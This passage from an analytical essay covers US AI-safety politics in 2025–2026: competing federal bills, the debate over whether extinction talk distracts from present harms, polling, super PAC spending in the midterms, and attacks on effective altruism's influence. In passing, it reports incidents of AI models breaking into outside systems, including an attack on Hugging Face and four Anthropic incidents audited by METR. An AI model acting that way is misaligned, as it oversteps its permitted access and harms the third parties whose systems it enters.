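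Under Anthropic's proposed bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act directly. If a later version of that act required the secretary to go to a judge in Washington, Anthropic's influence would be an obvious possible explanation.

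AI safety groups seem to have had more effect on the House bill by opposing it in public. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Leicht writes that prominent safety groups rejected the draft for this reason, despite its safety rules, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate asking it to let states go further than federal law. Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

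Trahan moved towards what the safety groups had publicly demanded. But unions and child safety groups also opposed the original version, and Democrats had just won control of Congress, so she needed fewer Republican votes.

### Has catastrophic risk crowded out present harms?

Congress took up AI again in 2025 and 2026, so Suresh Venkatasubramanian's fear in 2023 that it would make only one serious attempt to address the subject has not come true. He and Deborah Raji also made a larger claim that is harder to check, that talk of extinction takes time away from present harms.

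*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. Critics allege, for example, that talk of extinction encourages hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. For this to be true, hype and investment must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the growth must have drawn attention away from those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment led to the fear. It accepts, though, that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

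Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was and how serious it would be.

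As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction theory were right. The 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran.

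One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after the same correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Participants in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

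These are good experiments for testing whether reading about extinction makes people dismiss discrimination or job losses, but they measure reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of hearing the same message for years. More importantly, participants can rate both dangers as very serious without having to choose between them, as a committee must when it divides limited hearing time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on institutions' agendas and funding. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

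No known count of congressional AI bills and hearings by topic covers the years before and after the network's fellows arrived. The available examples are mixed. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined licensing with privacy, civil rights and child protection. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Congress has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk.

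The House's 2026 package is a useful comparison because its sponsors split it up by subject. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee in September. The original draft covered research funding, teacher training and the workforce as well as safety. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that the draft would punish people who use AI to impersonate government officials. Catastrophic risk did not hold up the other bills. But neither account mentions new federal rules on bias or copyright, two of the subjects Raji named, so the package does not show that her concerns got enough attention.

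Protections against present harms can also be weakened for other reasons. In June 2026 Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, in a directive that replaced a Biden one on national security that had emphasised civil rights and privacy. The network's warnings probably did not cause that change. Britain's decision in 2025 to end the AI Security Institute's work on bias fits the objection better, because the institute kept its work on catastrophic risk.

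In the September letter to the Senate, consumer groups joined safety groups in asking for binding rules on advanced AI. The groups called these rules the minimum and said child safety rules for chatbots also deserved attention. Raji might reasonably object to that order of priorities. Leicht has the opposite worry, that safety groups depend so heavily on allies with other concerns that they turn down good deals on catastrophic risk.

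Researchers could settle more of this by counting. AGORA, the database that holds the 2023 framework, would be a good place to start because it labels AI laws and proposals by theme. However, it belongs to CSET, which relies on the network's largest funder. Researchers would need to distinguish between a fall in the attention a topic gets and a fall in its share of attention. Suppose Congress went from 10 AI hearings a year to 40, and from 5 on discrimination to 8. Discrimination's share would have dropped from half of the hearings to a fifth, even though Congress held more hearings on it. To attribute a shift to the network, researchers would also need to show that committees with its fellows or advisers shifted more than similar committees without them.

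### Do safety rules favour large companies?

Raji predicted that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed with him.

Each argument is right about a different kind of rule. The cost of an audit does not grow in proportion to a company's sales, so a rule that applies to everyone is hardest on small companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. If the rule exempts companies below $500 million, a start-up earning $100 million pays nothing, as Levine expected, but a challenger just past the threshold still pays a share of revenue 100 times larger than the $50 billion company does.

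Levine's defence fits the 2026 drafts better than the 2023 framework he was asked about. That framework has no exemption for small companies and would require licences for models used in facial recognition, which a small firm could build. The 2026 House draft places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's proposal covers companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded new company that has no products yet.

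Large companies could still benefit from the details of Anthropic's bill, which would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also set a high bar for halting a model, and its override of some state laws would help companies that operate nationwide. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these provisions, though they would also protect the smaller developers that the bill covered.

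An exemption from antitrust law could favour the leaders more directly. Gold (2026) reports on an attempt to create one in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Companies that agree with each other to slow down risk breaking competition law, so an exemption might help them avoid a dangerous race. It could also let them agree on standards that keep rivals out. Hawley rejected both the exemption and any role for the companies in writing the rules. The groups that signed the September letter also insisted that the government set the standards.

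Several AI companies now support some form of regulation, which critics may take as proof that regulation benefits them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Companies may support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. They may also want to avoid an accident that would damage the whole industry, or prefer one federal law to many state ones.

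The existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois offer a better test of Raji's prediction than the companies' motives do. Researchers could check whether developers near a legal threshold limit their growth, sell themselves to larger companies or drop plans to train more powerful models. If new competitors keep crossing the thresholds at the same rate as before, the prediction will look weaker for such rules.

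## Polls, elections and public campaigns

Open Philanthropy recruited its first technology fellows in 2021, when few voters had an opinion on advanced AI. By the end of 2026, pollsters regularly asked about it, two rival groups had spent more than $100 million on it in congressional elections, and Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. These developments help show whether voters reject the AI safety network's aims or share them without having asked the network to pursue them.

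### What people told pollsters

In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British politicians. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations that do not campaign about extinction, had run a larger British survey a few months earlier. In the United States, Gallup ran a poll in spring 2025 with a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded.

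Later American polls asked more directly about catastrophe. Nolan and Forlini cite one by Politico, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprints results from David Shor, a Democratic pollster. After the November 2026 elections, a syndicated news report in NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, gave figures from NBC's exit poll. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) covers an event where Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described his own findings.

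| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove their systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
| YouGov, January 2025 | The same | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 British adults | Whether laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% yes |
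| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Politico, reported September 2026 | Americans | Whether AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% yes |
| Shor, autumn 2026 | American voters | Whether AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Whether AI will harm society more than help it | Two-thirds yes |
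| Cygnal, November 2026 | Midterm voters | What drove their vote | 1% AI, the lowest of all the options |

Respondents can say that companies should prove their products safe without giving anything up, and ControlAI wants laws requiring such proof. Gallup's result is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback, slower development. Shor's wording is loose, since a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still agree that AI "could" threaten humanity. But he also found that large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after hearing about the risk from China.

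Support for rules was broad before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and belief in a serious danger was common afterwards. These polls make it hard to argue that the network wants something most people oppose.

Few voters put AI first, however. It ranked 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's poll, about level with crime, even though its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the network, doubted that the shift in opinion would be as large after adjusting for how little most people think about AI.

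AI came last when Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. Data centres appeared more important in two exit polls, but a person can call any number of issues major. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that they were a major factor for more than half of voters.

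Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear that AI will cause human extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which its designers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

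### Agreement and permission

A poll can show that the public agrees with an adviser, but agreement does not authorise the adviser to act on the public's behalf. The people who answered the poll did not choose him and cannot dismiss him. They also chose from answers that a pollster wrote. An 80% majority for safety rules could support licensing, liability for damage or independent audits, and nobody asked respondents whether the rules should apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

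When voters pay little attention to a policy, insiders usually settle its details. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this argument about company takeovers in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared several countries and found that business managers tended to get the rules they wanted while the subject stayed obscure, because politicians relied on their expertise. Once many voters cared, politicians had a reason to defy the managers. The AI safety network is not a business lobby, but in 2021 and 2022 it had the same advantage of knowing a subject that few voters followed.

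Politicians can safely ignore a popular policy when few people vote on it. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a House race and 1% of them, or 2,000, choose a candidate based on AI alone. If 80% of those want stricter rules, the candidate who promises them gains 1,600 votes and loses 400. The net gain of 1,200 votes is 0.6% of the total, too little to decide most races.

Politicians may still worry that a future opponent will make AI a bigger issue. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted after the elections that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending, according to the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried. By then, some members were already seeking meetings with Nate Soares and other advocates.

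### Two groups with money for elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. It wants light federal regulation and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It does most of its election work through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.

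The group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The larger figure covers the group's several committees and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can pay for advertisements about AI without naming its donors.

Former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future and support stricter AI rules. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and had given it $40 million for the year by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That was half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions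 of dollars into 2026 election*.

People from the industry also gave their own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave to one of Public First's affiliates.

Staff could also influence their employers' leaders. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. Bores blamed "oligarchs" for his defeat, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against him.

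On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Many of the signatories presumably owned shares in their employers, but because the letter was public, critics could read the request and dispute it.

### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that industry-backed super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. The winners included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, well under half of what it had announced, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates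 won.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate does not mean that it spent its money better. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners (0.95 × 40 + 0.5 × 8) even if its money changes nothing.

In one of their more expensive efforts, groups on the industry's side spent more than $4 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent campaigned on technology, including online protections for children. But Democrats did well across the country that night, so AI alone cannot explain the result. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats even after adjusting for party and ideology, but this association does not show that the issue changed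 anyone's vote.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that the groups spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Far fewer people vote in primaries, and in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

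Local ballots gave voters a more direct say. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests, with voters approving 27 measures against development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it. Those voters authorised their local governments to restrict data centres, but they were not asked who should test AI models or whether companies should need permission to train them.

### Does campaigning make the network accountable?

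Part of the criticism of fellowships and private briefings does not apply to election spending. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, opponents can answer their advertisements, and voters can reject the candidates they support. By contrast, the public learned about Jeff Alstott's 2023 licensing draft only because a reporter obtained his email.

Winning candidates can also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, who also benefited greatly from the group's support, has called for "federal guardrails".

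Election spending strengthens the objection to unequal influence. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center described Leading the Future's backers to Scripps News as "a really small group of people". Public First's nonprofit gets half its money from one company, Anthropic, which would have to obey many of the rules that Public First's candidates want to write. A Public First spokesperson told The New Republic that AI was too important to let "a few billionaires" decide its future, an argument that also applies to Anthropic's founders.

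Left-wing critics disagree about how to respond. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, said he would prefer neither group to exist but was glad some of the money supported regulation. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called on House Democrats to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", a term that would include donors on both sides.

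A super PAC can also influence legislators without spending anything on them. A member who saw $8 million spent against Bores may drop a bill to avoid the same treatment, and no campaign filing would record that decision. The industry's side gains more from this fear because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so his side has to persuade only 41 senators to oppose a bill.

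Candidates who win seats with Public First's help gain the authority to legislate, but that authority does not extend to Horizon's fellows or RAND's advisers, who work for separate organisations. Tax law bars charities such as Horizon from supporting candidates. Voters who dislike the fellowships would have to vote against the members who host fellows, and they would need to know who those members are.

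### The campaign against effective altruism

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggeration before most officials had heard of effective altruism. In May 2025 he said loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that the company was promoting them with "simply no evidence" for its level of alarm. By October he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Freedom Bunker's sympathetic account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared a proposed body for testing new models to the queue at a driving-licence office.

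He later extended the charge to the nonprofits. According to Khaleej Times, he argued that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

Sacks is right that Anthropic could profit from regulation that hurts its competitors more. Mowshowitz replies that AI companies discourage their current staff from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if they were spreading fear for profit. His claim about staff is too sweeping. According to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning within an hour and a half and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

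In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". These officials had their own dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on military uses.

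That month a memo attacking the movement also circulated inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of caring more about shrimp than families. The memo named Amodei among the movement's builders, although he denies belonging to it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she doesn't identify with the term. They nonetheless have the ties that the memo listed, such as her marriage to Holden Karnofsky.

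A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote the unpublished memo about AI and gave it privately to officials. The public found out because somebody leaked it. Critics of the AI safety network object to this kind of access.

Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired effective altruism, at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he replies that the administration misunderstands a movement whose aims include saving lives and reducing suffering. He cites an estimate that donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists despise ordinary people, but it does not address how some of them gained influence over AI policy.

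In the Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleges that the company's allies back supposedly independent organisations that warn about AI. One target of such criticism is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows in newsrooms including the Guardian's. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, notes that Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund Tarbell through his philanthropy. Editors should tell readers about such funding, especially in articles about Anthropic. To show that the funding biased the coverage, a critic would have to find that the fellows treated Anthropic more gently than other reporters did, or that a funder interfered with a story.

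Many of the movement's opponents have their own interests. Sacks invests in technology companies. Shyam Sankar, who compared AI safety to Marxism, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military. A Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" in an interview with Curi and Caputo had invested in an AI company. Trump and his allies also faced an election, and Nolan and Forlini suggest that they feared regulation would damage a stock market that relied heavily on AI companies. These interests do not make the critics wrong, any more than Moskovitz's investment makes Horizon's fellows wrong.

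### The Stanford Review's links

The Stanford Review makes the most detailed version of the coordination charge. It alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-ordered slowdown and used four events to promote it: the employees' letter in July, METR and Redwood Research's August report on the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation in September, and an essay by Amodei four days later.

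**Shared funders.** The July letter disclosed that two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. The Future of Life Institute has also supported Encode. The Review states that Tallinn founded and leads both funders, but he is one of several co-founders of the institute, which the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run.

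The Review also connects Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, because he was a director at a philanthropic adviser that had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. He worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022.

Funders usually choose groups that already agree with them, so groups that share a funder may favor the same policy without anyone giving orders. Even *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks, concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post." Its better point is that Tallinn led the 2021 investment in Anthropic that Moskovitz joined. Tallinn funds advocates of AI rules and has backed a company that those rules would cover, and the groups he supports should disclose this when they lobby.

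Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked with the Roots of Progress Institute. The Review calls its founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist, but he is better known for promoting technological progress and has written about how his views differ from effective altruism. Adler and Hedley both used to work at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for why they helped organise a letter by AI company employees.

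The ties around METR are closer. It grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the August report, is married to Christiano and used to work for Coefficient Giving. Christiano also once shared a house with Amodei. The Review adds that a leader of Redwood once dated an executive convicted over FTX's collapse, but that relationship has no bearing on the report's accuracy.

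Such ties make coordination easier, but they don't show that it happened. They matter more for METR's work as an auditor. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic hired METR in September for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. Financial auditors must avoid close personal ties to their clients because outsiders have to trust their findings. Anthropic could address the same concern by letting a second team with no such ties check METR's conclusions.

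Several of the people named have accounts on effective altruism's online forum, some of them opened more than ten years ago. Anyone can open an account, and Carla Zoe Cremer used the forum to publish her complaints about how the movement treats its critics. An account therefore shows little more than an interest in the movement's debates.

The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account there was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people shared the post within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Some of them probably knew the post was coming.

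Later reporting strengthened this part of the charge. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, which saw an email in which DEY, a communications firm, tried to book an interview for Coxon. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". This was misleading if DEY was already working for him. DEY has advised Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has criticised the focus on extinction.

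Planning the publicity for a warning does not make the warning false. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accuses the movement of manipulating the media but accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. He also notes that Coxon left two months before his equity vested. To show that funders or Anthropic ran the campaign, critics would need to know who paid the firm, or find messages sent before 8 September about the resignation.

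**Donations and bills.** The Review also casts suspicion on the AI bills that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced two days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, since Anthropic ranks high among their campaign contributors. Companies cannot legally give to federal candidates from their own funds, so such rankings reflect gifts from employees or from a committee that employees fund. Obernolte had published a draft with similar safety rules in June, before the attack. Leading the Future also supported him in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, so if donations influenced his bill, it is unclear which side's did.

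The Review's own history shows how little a chain of associations can prove. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student in 1987 and later co-founded Palantir, whose technology chief has joined the attacks on effective altruism. A hostile reporter could cite these links to allege a plot by Palantir, with no more evidence than the Review has for the plot it alleges.
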